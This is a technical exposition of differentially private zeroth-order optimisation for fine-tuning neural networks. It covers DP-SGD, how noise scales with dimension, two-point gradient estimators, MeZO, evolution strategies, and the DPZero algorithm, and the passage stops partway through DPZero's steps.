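# Differentially private zeroth-order optimisation of neural networks and its dependence on dimension

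## Private training and the cost of noise in many dimensions

Differentially private zeroth-order optimisation combines two techniques to train neural networks on sensitive data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data, and training algorithms meet that limit by adding random noise. Zeroth-order optimisation trains a model using only the values of its loss, which saves memory because it doesn't compute gradients. So far, the combination has mainly been used to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller and often private dataset. Both techniques can perform worse as the number of trained parameters, the dimension d, grows, and current models have from hundreds of millions to many billions of parameters.

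### Losses, gradients and memory

A loss function f(x; ξ) measures how badly a model with parameters x does on one example ξ. For a dataset of n examples, training tries to make the average loss small:

F(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x; ξᵢ)

Here x is a list of d numbers. The gradient ∇F(x) is also a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves x a short way against the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same, but estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples instead of using all n. Methods that use gradients are called first-order methods.

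Two conditions recur in the theory. A loss is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so the norm of its gradient is at most L. It is ℓ-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, which limits how fast its gradient can change.

Software normally computes gradients by backpropagation. A forward pass runs an example through the network layer by layer and computes the loss, then a backward pass applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. The backward pass uses each layer's output, called its activations, so these must stay in memory until it reaches that layer. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Checkpointing reduces this difference in memory by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the others when needed. In the analysis in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*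 (2025), it stores those of √k out of k layers. Dropping the backward pass altogether can still save a lot of memory. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a processor that could fit only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with backpropagation.

### Differential privacy

The definition now standard in machine learning, as Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, set it out, compares two runs of the same randomised algorithm A on neighbouring datasets D and D′, which differ in one example. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

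P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

At ε = 1, one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from the slack δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, because an algorithm that exposed each record with probability δ would expose δn records on average. In deep learning, practitioners commonly accept ε up to about 10.

"Differ in one example" has two common meanings. Under add-or-remove, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks, while under replace-one, both have n records and one record is different. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replace-one, and comparing ε values between papers requires knowing which definition each paper uses.

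The sensitivity Δ of a released quantity is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. A sum of numbers between −1 and 1 has sensitivity 1 under add-or-remove and 2 under replace-one. An average of n vectors, each of length at most C, has sensitivity 2C/n under replace-one. The Gaussian mechanism makes such a quantity private by adding independent normal noise to each of its coordinates, with standard deviation

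σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε below 1. This formula contains no d. Any later computation on the noisy result is automatically just as private, provided it does not go back to the data.

Training uses the data at each of its T steps, and the simplest composition rule adds up the ε and δ of all the steps. Finer rules let the privacy loss grow only with √T. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which σ = 2Δ√(2T log(e + ε/δ))/ε is enough noise for T releases. Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, an effect called amplification by subsampling. If a step uses each example only with probability q = B/n, an observer cannot be sure that a given example took part, and a small per-step ε shrinks to about qε.

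Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined these effects in the moments accountant, which tracks the moments of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio between the two output probabilities) and converts them to an (ε, δ) pair only at the end. For batches of 1% of the data, noise of four times the clipping threshold, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier composition theorem. The calculation assumes truly random batches, but many training programs shuffle the data and pass through it in order. The proven amplification is weaker for shuffled data, and Ponomareva and colleagues complain that papers often report the stronger figure anyway.

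### One step of DP-SGD

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, applies the Gaussian mechanism to the gradient at every step. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of about B examples and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each.
2. Clip each gradient to length at most C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise drawn from N(0, m²C²I), and divide by B.
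4. Move the parameters against the resulting vector, by a step size α.

The number m is the noise multiplier. The matrix I in the noise distribution means that the noise is isotropic, that is, independent and of equal size in all d coordinates. The method has hardly changed in ten years, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the same formulas as Abadi and colleagues.

Each example's gradient must be clipped before averaging, because clipping only the average would not limit how much one unusual example contributes to it. A low clipping threshold C distorts the average gradient, while a high one adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists high sensitivity to the choice of C and other settings among the method's practical problems.

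Private training can also use a lot of memory. Gong and Li (2025) point out in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* that a plain implementation stores a gradient of d numbers for each of the B examples in a batch. For a model of 355 million parameters and a batch of 64, at four bytes per number, the gradients alone take about 91 gigabytes. More careful implementations avoid this storage by computing only the lengths of the individual gradients and then reweighting the losses in another backward pass, but they still need backpropagation.

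After the division by B, each coordinate of the averaged gradient carries noise of standard deviation σ = mC/B. (Some papers write σ for the multiplier m instead.) Abadi and colleagues proved that, for ε not too large, a multiplier proportional to q√(T log(1/δ))/ε suffices. Substituting q = B/n gives

σ ∝ C √(T log(1/δ)) / (nε)

More data and a looser privacy target reduce the noise per coordinate, while more steps increase it. Model size has no effect, and neither does batch size, which cancels out.

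### How long the noise is

The noise vector gets longer as the model grows. Each of its d coordinates contributes σ² to the expected squared length, so the total is dσ² and the typical length is σ√d. RoBERTa-large, a language model used in many private fine-tuning experiments, has 355 million parameters, and the square root of 355 million is about 18,800. Noise of typical size σ on a single number therefore has a typical length of about 18,800σ on the model's full gradient. The signal does not grow this way, because an average of clipped gradients has length at most C in any dimension.

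With the plausible settings C = 1, m = 1 and batches of 1,000 examples, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the whole noise vector has length about 18.8, while the signal has length at most 1. Reducing the noise to the signal's maximum length would take batches of nearly 19,000 examples.

Training can survive a ratio like this because the noise points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. Its component along the true gradient has standard deviation σ, just as if only one number had been noisy. The harm comes through curvature. For an ℓ-smooth loss, if no clipping occurs and the step size α is at most 1/ℓ, one noisy step of full-batch gradient descent changes the loss, in expectation, to at most

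F(x) − (α/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (ℓα²/2) dσ²

The gradient part of the update lowers the loss, while the noise raises it in every direction where the loss surface curves upwards. The factor d in the last term comes from assuming the worst case, in which the surface curves with full strength ℓ in all d directions at once.

### What private first-order methods guarantee

A neural network's loss is not convex (bowl-shaped), and no general theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find its lowest point. Theorists instead try to show that it reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. They usually measure success by the expected squared gradient norm, E‖∇F(x)‖², at a randomly chosen step of the run. This is an imperfect proxy because, as Ponomareva and colleagues note, many well-performing networks never reach such a point.

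The one-step inequality leads almost directly to the standard rate. Summing it over T steps with α = 1/ℓ bounds the average squared gradient norm by

2ℓ(F(x₀) − F*)/T + dσ²

where x₀ is the starting point and F* the lowest possible loss. Longer training shrinks the optimisation error 2ℓ(F(x₀) − F*)/T, but σ² grows in proportion to T, so the privacy error dσ² rises. The two balance when T is of order nε/√(d log(1/δ)), and the bound becomes, up to constants,

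ρ = √(d log(1/δ)) / (nε)

Wang, Ye and Xu (2018), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization Revisited*, proved this rate for noisy full-batch gradient descent on Lipschitz, smooth losses. The rate depends on √d, although the noise term contains d, because larger models are best trained for fewer steps.

Later algorithms improve on the standard rate of ρ. *Momentum Aggregation for Private Non-convex ERM* (Tran and Cutkosky, 2022) uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization* (Arora, Bassily and colleagues, 2022) uses variance reduction, which updates an earlier gradient estimate instead of computing a new one at each step. A smooth loss has similar gradients at nearby points, so the change in a gradient needs less noise than the gradient itself. Both methods take advantage of this.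 Ignoring logarithmic factors, both papers bound the gradient norm by ρ^(2/3). The bound on the squared norm is therefore ρ^(4/3), which is smaller than ρ when ρ is below 1.

It is still not known whether this is the best possible. Arora and colleagues also proved that on some datasets every private algorithm leaves a gradient norm of at least order ρ, or ρ² when squared. *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) cites this as the best known lower bound for non-convex losses, and *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025) lists the optimal rate as unknown.

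For convex losses, the best achievable dependence on dimension is known up to logarithmic factors. The result applies when each example's loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz, the parameters are confined to a bounded region, and δ is much smaller than 1/n. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) showed that for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm there is a dataset on which, with probability at least 1/3, the average loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times min(1, √d/(nε)). (They state the bound for the sum over examples, which is n times larger.) A noisy form of SGD nearly attains this bound.

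In the proof, each example is a vector v with entries ±1/√d, its loss is the linear function −⟨x, v⟩, and x must lie in the unit ball. The minimiser points in the direction of the average example, so an accurate private optimiser would also give accurate private estimates of d separate averages, which earlier work had shown to be impossible. The theorem covers every private algorithm, including zeroth-order ones. However, it is a worst-case result, and its proof uses data that carry information in all d coordinates.

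Fine-tuning seems to be far from that worst case. For RoBERTa with 10,000 examples and ε = 1, the balancing number of steps nε/√d is about 0.5, even before the logarithm, so with the other constants near 1 the theory would imply that training is not worthwhile at all. Experiments contradict this. Zhang and colleagues cite results for the language model GPT-2 at ε = 6.8, where private fine-tuning lowered BLEU, a measure of text quality, by 5.1 points for a version with 345 million parameters and by only 4.3 for one with 1.5 billion. Oh's *Private Fine-tuning of LLMs without Backpropagation* restricts the observation to pretrained models. A likely explanation is that the loss has strong curvature in only a few directions during fine-tuning, a property that its effective rank measures.

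Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from two loss values, measured a short distance forwards and backwards along a random direction. This removes the main computational burden of DP-SGD, since each example contributes a single number instead of a gradient with d entries. But a random direction in a space of 355 million dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, and even without privacy these methods can need on the order of d times as many steps as gradient descent in the worst case. Each extra step uses the data again, so more noise is needed to keep the same privacy guarantee. If privacy noise adds a factor of √d and gradient estimation a factor of d, the question is whether the two multiply to d^(3/2) or whether a method that takes only one number from each example can avoid part of that increase.

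## Estimating a gradient from two loss values

Let u be the random direction along which a zeroth-order method perturbs the parameters, a vector of length about √d, and let the smoothing parameter λ be a small positive number that sets the size of the perturbation. For one example, the directional difference is

D = (f(x + λu) − f(x − λu)) / (2λ)

and the zeroth-order gradient estimate is the vector g = D·u. The optimiser then uses g in place of the gradient, most simply in the step x → x − αg.

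For small λ, a first-order expansion gives f(x ± λu) ≈ f(x) ± λ u·∇f(x). The term f(x) cancels in the difference, so D ≈ u·∇f(x), the slope along u. Multiplying by u gives g ≈ uuᵀ∇f(x), where uuᵀ is the d × d matrix with entries uᵢuⱼ. If u is uniform on the sphere of radius √d, the average of this matrix is the identity. Flipping the sign of one coordinate of u leaves its distribution unchanged, so uᵢuⱼ averages zero when i ≠ j. The d squares uᵢ² add up to d, so by symmetry each averages 1. The average of g therefore approaches ∇f(x) as λ goes to 0.

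A Gaussian vector u, whose d entries are independent standard normal numbers, also satisfies E[uuᵀ] = I, and rescaling it to length √d gives a uniformly random point on the sphere. Zhang and colleagues used the sphere in their proofs and Gaussian vectors in most of their experiments. When they compared the two in private fine-tuning on two sentiment tasks, the accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Some papers use a unit vector w instead. With a displacement h = λ√d, the same estimate is then d·(f(x + hw) − f(x − hw))/(2h)·w, which has an explicit factor of d.

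All examples in a batch share one u, so the average of their directional differences equals the directional difference of the batch's average loss.

### The loss that the estimate really follows

For λ above 0 the estimate is slightly biased as an estimate of ∇f, but it is an unbiased estimate of something else. Define the smoothed loss

f_λ(x) = E[f(x + λv)]

where v is uniform in the solid ball of radius √d. This is the average of f over a ball of radius λ√d around x. The average of g is exactly ∇f_λ(x), for every λ above 0. In one dimension the proof takes a line. There u is ±1, f_λ(x) is the average of f over the interval from x − λ to x + λ, and the derivative of that average is (f(x + λ) − f(x − λ))/(2λ), which is the estimate. With Gaussian u the same result holds, with v Gaussian too.

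If f is ℓ-smooth, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of each side of the difference by ℓλ²d/2 and obtain ‖∇f_λ(x) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (ℓ/2)λd^(3/2). A tighter bound on the bias is ℓλ√d, because ∇f_λ(x) is an average of true gradients at points within λ√d of x. For 355 million parameters and λ = 10⁻³, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, the first bound is about 3.3 billion times ℓ and the second about 19 times ℓ, and neither guarantees an accurate estimate. The actual bias depends on how the curvature changes. It is zero for a quadratic loss, because the second-order terms of the two losses cancel. For Gaussian directions, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the leading term of the bias as (λ²/2)∇Δf, where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f.

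### One loss, two losses

*Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) states that, for Gaussian u, the one-point, forward-difference and central-difference estimates all have mean ∇f_λ(x), so a second loss value is not needed to get the correct mean. The estimates differ in their variance and in how many loss evaluations they need for K directions at the same x.

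| Estimate | Formula | Evaluations for K directions | Behaviour at small λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point | f(x + λu)u/λ | K | length grows like 1/λ |
| Forward difference | (f(x + λu) − f(x))u/λ | K + 1 | slope is off by about (λ/2)uᵀ∇²f(x)u |
| Central difference | (f(x + λu) − f(x − λu))u/(2λ) | 2K | slope is off by order λ² |

The one-point estimate contains the term f(x)u/λ, which has mean zero but is large when λ is small. Subtracting a second loss removes this term. Both losses must be computed on the same examples so that anything they share, such as the difficulty of the batch, also cancels. Malladi and colleagues briefly tested a one-point method on language models, hoping to halve the computation per step, and found it less efficient than the central difference for the same number of forward passes.

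### A calculation in three dimensions

Take f(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) at the point x = (2, 1, 2). The loss is 4.5, the gradient is (2, 1, 2) with length 3, and the smoothness constant ℓ is 1. Let u = (1, 1, −1), which has length √3, and λ = 0.1.

The loss is 4.615 at the forward point (2.1, 1.1, 1.9) and 4.415 at the backward point (1.9, 0.9, 2.1). The directional difference is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the estimate is (1, 1, −1). Its third coordinate has the wrong sign, and its cosine similarity with the true gradient is only 0.19. The forward difference would have given a slope of 1.15 instead of 1, and the one-point estimate would have multiplied u by 46.15.

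Suppose u can be any of the eight vectors with entries ±1, which also satisfy E[uuᵀ] = I. Opposite vectors give the same estimate, so there are four cases:

| u | Directional difference | Estimate g | Squared length of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 5 | (5, 5, 5) | 75 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3 | (3, −3, 3) | 27 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The four estimates average exactly (2, 1, 2), the true gradient. Their squared lengths average 27, three times the gradient's squared length of 9.

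Gradient descent with step size 1 reaches the minimum of this loss in one step. The zeroth-order method with the same step size overshoots because of the estimate's extra length, and the loss after one step averages 9, twice its starting value. With step size 1/3, the loss falls by 1.5 on average, a third of the decrease from gradient descent with step size 1.

### Why the number of steps grows with d

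The same calculation works in any dimension. On the sphere ‖u‖² is always d, and E[(u·∇f)²] = ∇fᵀE[uuᵀ]∇f = ‖∇f‖². As λ goes to 0, therefore,

E‖g‖² = d‖∇f‖²

For Gaussian u, if the first coordinate axis lies along the gradient, the estimate's expected squared length is ‖∇f‖² E[u₁²(u₁² + … + u_d²)]. The expectation equals 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2, so the expected squared length is (d + 2)‖∇f‖². Kaya and Hashemi give the variance as (d + 1)‖∇f‖², and adding the squared length of the mean, ‖∇f‖², gives the same result.

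The cosine of the angle between g and the gradient has a typical size of 1/√d. For RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, that is about 0.00005, or an angle of 89.997 degrees, so almost all of the step is perpendicular to the gradient. In the limit of small λ, the step never points uphill, because g·∇f = (u·∇f)² cannot be negative.

For an ℓ-smooth loss, the expected loss after one step is at most

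F(x) − α‖∇F(x)‖² + (ℓα²/2) d‖∇F(x)‖²

The best step size is α = 1/(ℓd), which guarantees an expected decrease of ‖∇F(x)‖²/(2ℓd). Gradient descent can use α = 1/ℓ, which guarantees a decrease of ‖∇F(x)‖²/(2ℓ). The zeroth-order method's guaranteed decrease per step is d times smaller, so it needs about d times as many steps. As with privacy noise, the factor d comes from assuming full curvature in every direction, and a loss with small effective rank allows much larger steps.

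Rescaling u changes the estimate's mean and scatter by the same factor, so it does not reduce the scatter relative to the mean. Gong and Li draw u from a sphere of radius d^(1/4) so that the estimate has about the same length as the gradient, which makes the two easier to mix in one update, but the mean of the estimate then shrinks to ∇f/√d.

### Averaging K directions

An optimiser can try K independent directions at the same x and average the K estimates. The expected squared length of the average is

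((d + K − 1)/K) ‖∇f‖²

because the K squared terms contribute d‖∇f‖² each, the K(K − 1) cross terms contribute ‖∇f‖² each, and the total is divided by K². As long as K is far below d, the permitted step size rises about K-fold and the number of steps falls about K-fold.

But each step now takes 2K loss evaluations. To match the guaranteed progress of one gradient-descent step, the method needs about 2(d + K − 1) evaluations, which is 2d for K = 1 and nearly 4d for K = d, so averaging saves no computation by this measure. Malladi and colleagues found K = 1 the most efficient choice in their brief tests. A large K does allow many processors to evaluate the directions at the same time, whereas steps have to follow one another.

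### Choosing λ in 16-bit arithmetic

Reducing λ lowers the bias of the central difference but amplifies rounding error. The bias is about aλ², where a depends on the third derivatives along u. If rounding makes each computed loss wrong by up to e, the estimate can be wrong by up to a further e/λ. The sum aλ² + e/λ is smallest at λ = (e/(2a))^(1/3), so coarser arithmetic requires a larger λ.

Fine-tuning often uses 16-bit numbers. In the fp16 format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding both losses to this format could make the directional difference at λ = 10⁻³ wrong by up to 0.5. Software can compute the final loss more precisely, but rounding inside the network remains. The bf16 format has coarser spacing, about 0.008 between 1 and 2, so adding 0.001 to a parameter equal to 1 does not change it.

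Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The benchmark *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) treats 16-bit storage as an advantage of zeroth-order methods, because they do not differentiate the model. Its first-order runs computed gradients in 16 bits but stored the model in 32. In that mode, plain SGD used 98 gigabytes of memory for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model.

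Feng and Huang (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Zeroth-Order LLM Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Bayesian Subspace Optimizer*, found 16-bit training much less reliable. On OPT-13B in bf16, existing zeroth-order methods had erratic loss curves, and some runs diverged. Adding and then subtracting the same perturbation did not fully restore the parameters, and some processor operations caused identical inputs to produce different losses. The estimated slopes also grew late in training, which they attribute to limited precision.

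The direction can have very coarse entries. *QuZO* (2025) fine-tunes models stored in low-precision formats, and perturbations with only two bits per entry worked well on RoBERTa-large. This fits the derivation, which needs E[uuᵀ] = I, a condition that the ±1 vectors in the three-dimensional example satisfy.

### Origins

In 1952, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz introduced a procedure that optimises a function from noisy measurements by estimating slopes with finite differences. Central differences applied to one coordinate at a time take 2d measurements per gradient. James Spall's 1992 simultaneous perturbation method, SPSA, moves all coordinates at once and takes only two. His original formula uses the reciprocals 1/uᵢ, so the directions cannot be Gaussian, because Gaussian entries can be arbitrarily close to zero. When the entries are ±1, each reciprocal equals its entry, so the formula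 is the same as the one above.

These early methods lacked bounds showing the effect of dimension, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny supplied such bounds for Gaussian directions in a 2011 preprint, published in 2017, and found that the number of evaluations increases by a factor of d. The review *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that the idea behind their algorithm is much older, but credits them with perhaps the first worst-case guarantee of this kind for losses that are neither smooth nor convex.

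They also considered a version that uses the exact slope u·∇f instead of a difference. For a neural network, software can compute this slope alongside a forward pass. Using the exact slope removes λ and the errors it introduces. Malladi and colleagues note that u must then stay in memory, so the method uses slightly more than twice the memory of inference (running the model without training it).

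### What the lower bound rules out

Could a cleverer choice of points avoid the factor d? Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that in general it cannot. In their setting, an algorithm minimises an average loss over a ball of radius R. At each of k steps it chooses two points and learns the loss of one fresh random example at both. The losses are linear, f(x; ξ) = x·ξ, with E‖ξ‖² ≤ G². For every algorithm there is a distribution of examples on which the expected excess over the minimum is at least

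(GR/24) · min(1, √(d/k))

Methods that use the gradient of each example achieve an error of order GR/√k after k steps, so they need on the order of G²R²/η² steps to reach an error of η. Any method limited to pairs of losses needs d times as many in the worst case. Duchi and colleagues also proved that random directions achieve this rate on smooth convex losses, which settles the dependence on dimension in that setting. Using m evaluations per example lowers the error by a factor of √m, so the total number of evaluations needed for a given error stays the same. With a single evaluation per example, the number of steps needed rises to order d²/η² for general convex losses.

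The theorem covers adaptive and randomised algorithms, including ones that do not estimate gradients. It does not rule out fast progress on a particular loss with favourable structure. It also does not apply to exact values of one fixed loss. The difficulty in the theorem comes from seeing a new random example at each step, while d + 1 evaluations completely determine a fixed linear function. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) distinguishes these two settings and cites two 2026 papers that prove bounds for exact values of non-smooth convex losses. The theorem concerns the excess loss on convex problems, whereas the non-convex theory of private training usually bounds the gradient norm.

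### How MeZO saves memory

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, in 100,000 zeroth-order steps and came within 5 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning when they had 512 examples per class. The lower bound makes such training look impractical, because it allows an error of GR/24, a fixed fraction of the scale of the problem, for any number of steps k below d.

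Their method, MeZO, uses the central difference with one Gaussian direction per step. A plain implementation would store u, which is as large as the model, and so double the memory of inference. MeZO stores only the seed of the random number generator and produces u again whenever it needs it:

1. Draw a batch and a random seed s.
2. Generate u from s, add λu to the parameters in place, and compute the batch loss.
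3. Reset the generator to s, generate the same u, subtract 2λu, and compute the loss again.
4. Reset the generator, generate u a third time, and add λu to restore the parameters.
5. Compute the directional difference D, generate u a fourth time, and subtract αDu.

The program can perturb the parameters one at a time, so it never stores the full vector u in memory. Perturbing a whole weight matrix at once is faster in practice but takes extra memory for the largest matrix, 0.86 gigabytes in a 66-billion-parameter model.

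Using seeds also keeps the record of training small. The seeds determine every direction, so one initial seed and the list of directional differences are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the original, without the training data or any forward passes. At two bytes per step, a record of 20,000 steps takes less than 0.1 megabytes. LoRA, a popular method that trains small additional matrices, needs 38 megabytes for the same model.

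On OPT-13B, MeZO and its variants came within one point of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks, using about a twelfth of the memory. They took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, which is only 32 times as many for a model with 13 billion parameters. Malladi and colleagues attribute this modest factor to low effective rank. It also depends on phrasing each task as a text-completion prompt, so that fine-tuning resembles the model's original training. In a comparison that Oh reproduces, prompts raised the accuracy of the zeroth-order method from 51.9% to 89.6%, while first-order fine-tuning improved only from 81.4% to 92.7%.

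Zeroth-order training saves memory but can take longer than first-order training. *Harmony in Divergence* (2025) reports that zeroth-order training of RoBERTa on the SST-2 sentiment task cut memory use from 9.2 to 4.5 gigabytes but reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for first-order training. The first-order method needed 6.6% as many iterations and 12.3% as many processor hours.

### Non-private methods in 2025 and 2026

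Plain MeZO is still hard to beat on such tasks. In Feng and Huang's comparison on RoBERTa-large, it averaged 77.0% over five tasks, while three of its successors averaged between 68.8% and 74.1%. Their method, which combines several directions and adapts to the noise in the measured slopes, reached 77.3%. Its advantage was larger on OPT-13B, up to 6.7 points on average.

The larger change since 2023 has come from evolution strategies, which perturb a model in many random directions at once and average the directions, weighting each according to how well its perturbed model scores. With Gaussian perturbations, this is the same as the K-direction estimate. Evolution strategies suit tasks where the only signal is whether a finished answer is right, because such a score has no useful gradient with respect to the parameters.

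In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion, using only 30 directions per step and storing seeds as in MeZO. They measure one score per direction and subtract the group's average score, which replaces the second loss value. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result, their method raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, even though they used the same settings throughout and the reinforcement-learning settings were tuned for each model. However, Countdown is a narrow test.

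When each step uses many more directions, generating and applying the perturbations becomes the bottleneck. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) replaced each dense random matrix with a product of two thin ones. Their method, EGGROLL, made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster at large K and was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also trained a small language model from scratch in integer arithmetic, with up to 1,048,576 perturbations per step. They found that pretraining needs such large numbers of perturbations and concluded that two-point methods like MeZO are unsuitable for it.

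Kaya and Hashemi calculated that, for a square weight matrix of width 4,096, the simplest version of the thin matrices increases the variance of the estimate by only 0.098%. They then replaced EGGROLL's two evaluations per direction with one, comparing each score with the average of the others. In the same running time, this improved an 8-billion-parameter model by a further 14.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

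These results show that zeroth-order training can work with billions of parameters, but much of the recent progress relies on trying many directions per step. In private training, each additional direction requires more noise because it involves releasing another number computed from the data.

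## Adding noise to every coordinate or to one number

The simplest private zeroth-order method is DP-SGD with each example's gradient replaced by its zeroth-order estimate. Zhang and colleagues call this DPGD-0th. Their error bound for it grows as d^(3/2), as it would if the error factors from privacy and gradient estimation multiplied. But every estimate in a step lies along the same random direction, so nearly all of the noise that DPGD-0th adds is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues removed it by adding noise to one number per step instead of to all d coordinates. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024) independently made the same change in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*.

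### The direct combination

One step of DPGD-0th uses all n examples and runs as follows.

1. Draw u uniformly from the sphere of radius √d.
2. For each example i, compute the directional difference Dᵢ and form the estimate gᵢ = Dᵢu.
3. Clip each gᵢ to length at most C and average the results.
4. Add isotropic noise from N(0, σ²I) and move the parameters against the resulting vector, by a step size α.

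Zhang and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacement, so the average has sensitivity 2C/n, and their composition rule for T steps gives

σ = 4C √(2T log(e + ε/δ)) / (nε)

Suppose that each example's loss is L-Lipschitz and the average loss is ℓ-smooth. Their Theorem 1 then bounds the squared gradient norm at a randomly chosen step:

E‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ 16 (ℓ(F(x₀) − F*) + 2L²) · d√(d log(e + ε/δ)) / (nε)

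The theorem uses α = 1/(4ℓd), T = nε/√(d log(e + ε/δ)) and C = Ld, with λ small enough that the bias is minor. Noisy gradient descent has an error of order √d/(nε), so the theorem's bound is d times worse.

The bound is uninformative for a language model. The Lipschitz assumption alone keeps the squared gradient norm below L², so the theorem adds information only when nε exceeds 32d√(d log(e + ε/δ)). For RoBERTa-large at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that would take about 370 trillion examples.

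### Where the factors of d come from

Zhang and colleagues trace the dependence on dimension to the variance of the gradient estimate, the clipping threshold and the length of the noise vector. The variance limits the step size to order 1/(ℓd), as it does without privacy.

The threshold C = Ld is a worst-case bound. The points x + λu and x − λu are 2λ√d apart, so a directional difference can be as large as L√d. Multiplying it by u, which has length √d, gives a vector of length up to Ld. Setting C to this value simplifies the proof because clipping then never changes the vector. It also makes the noise very large, because σ is proportional to C and the noise's expected squared length, dσ², therefore grows as dC² = L²d³.

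A short calculation shows how these quantities combine. Write the expected squared length of one step's noise as A·dᵖ·T, where

A = 32L² log(e + ε/δ) / (n²ε²)

and p depends on the method. For DPGD-0th, p = 3. With α at most 1/(4ℓd) and λ negligible, one step changes the loss, in expectation, to at most

F(x) − (α/4)‖∇F(x)‖² + (ℓα²/2) · A dᵖ T

Summing over T steps bounds the average squared gradient norm by

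4(F(x₀) − F*)/(αT) + 2ℓA dᵖ · αT

As αT grows, the first term falls and the second rises. They balance when αT is proportional to 1/√(A dᵖ). The error is then of order d^(p/2)/(nε), ignoring the logarithm and the constants of the loss. With p = 3, this gives the d^(3/2) in Theorem 1. Noisy gradient descent can use C = L, which gives p = 1 and an error of order √d/(nε).

The step size and the number of steps appear only as the product αT. A method that takes d times as many steps, each d times shorter, needs d times the noise variance at every step. But the shorter steps reduce the effect of that variance by a factor of d², and there are d times as many of them, so the total effect of the noise is the same. The variance of the zeroth-order estimate therefore increases computing time but not the privacy error in this bound. The extra factor of d in Theorem 1 comes entirely from clipping at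 Ld instead of L.

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound from one analysis, using a threshold that nobody would choose in practice, so DPGD-0th may perform better than the bound suggests. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on TREC, a topic-classification task, at ε = 2, DPGD-0th reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 32.0% without fine-tuning and 82.0% with their scalar-noise method. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that, with straightforward noise injection, their model failed to converge and produced output almost indistinguishable from random noise. DPGD-0th also had the largest errors throughout when Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on quadratic losses with 20 to 2,000 parameters, tuning the step size, threshold and number of steps for each method.

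### Noise on one number

Since all the estimates in a step are multiples of u, clipping the vector Dᵢu to length C has the same effect as clipping the number Dᵢ to C/√d. The average of the clipped vectors is a single number multiplied by u. The vector u is random and does not depend on the data, so only the number could reveal anything about an example.

Zhang and colleagues named the algorithm that uses this fact DPZero. One step runs as follows.

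1. Draw u uniformly from the sphere of radius √d.
2. For each example i, compute the losses at x + λu and x − λu, and from them the directional difference Dᵢ.
3. Clip each Dᵢ to the interval from −C to C and average the results.
4. Draw one number z from N(0, σ²), with σ given by the same formula as before, and add it to the average.
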